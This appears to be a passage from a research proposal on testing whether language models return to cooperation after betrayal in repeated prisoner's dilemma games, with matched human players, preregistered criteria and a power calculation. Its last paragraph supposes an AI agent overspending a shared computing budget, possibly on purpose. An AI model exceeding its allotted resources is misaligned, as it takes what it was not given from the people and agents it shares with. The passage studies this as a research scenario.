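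Each model would play two versions of the game. In one, the prompt would state that the game lasts exactly 21 rounds. In the other, it would state that the game lasts at least 12 rounds and that each round from the 12th on has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, which also makes 21 rounds on average. Both versions leave at least three rounds after the last measured choice.

The instructions would come in ten wordings. Some would name the prisoner's dilemma, while others would use neutral labels or an unfamiliar story, with different payoffs and the options in random order. None would assign the model a role. With four partners, two endings and five runs of each combination, a model would play 400 games. Researchers would keep the raw answers and count unreadable ones as missing, not as defections. Before the first game, they would decide what result would support a claim, such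 as a return to cooperation at least 80 per cent of the time in each wording.

Human players should receive the same instructions, records and partners as the models. The main comparison should use each person's first game, since a model starts without practice. A study needs about 170 players in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between cooperation rates of 50 and 65 per cent, and more if behaviour varies between wordings.

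Researchers could then build the same betrayals into a real task. For example, two agents could share a computing budget while they work on separate programs, and one could overspend once, by accident or on purpose, before keeping to its share again. If the models that return to cooperation in the game are also the ones that go back to sharing the budget, the game would be somewhat useful for predicting forgiveness in real tasks.
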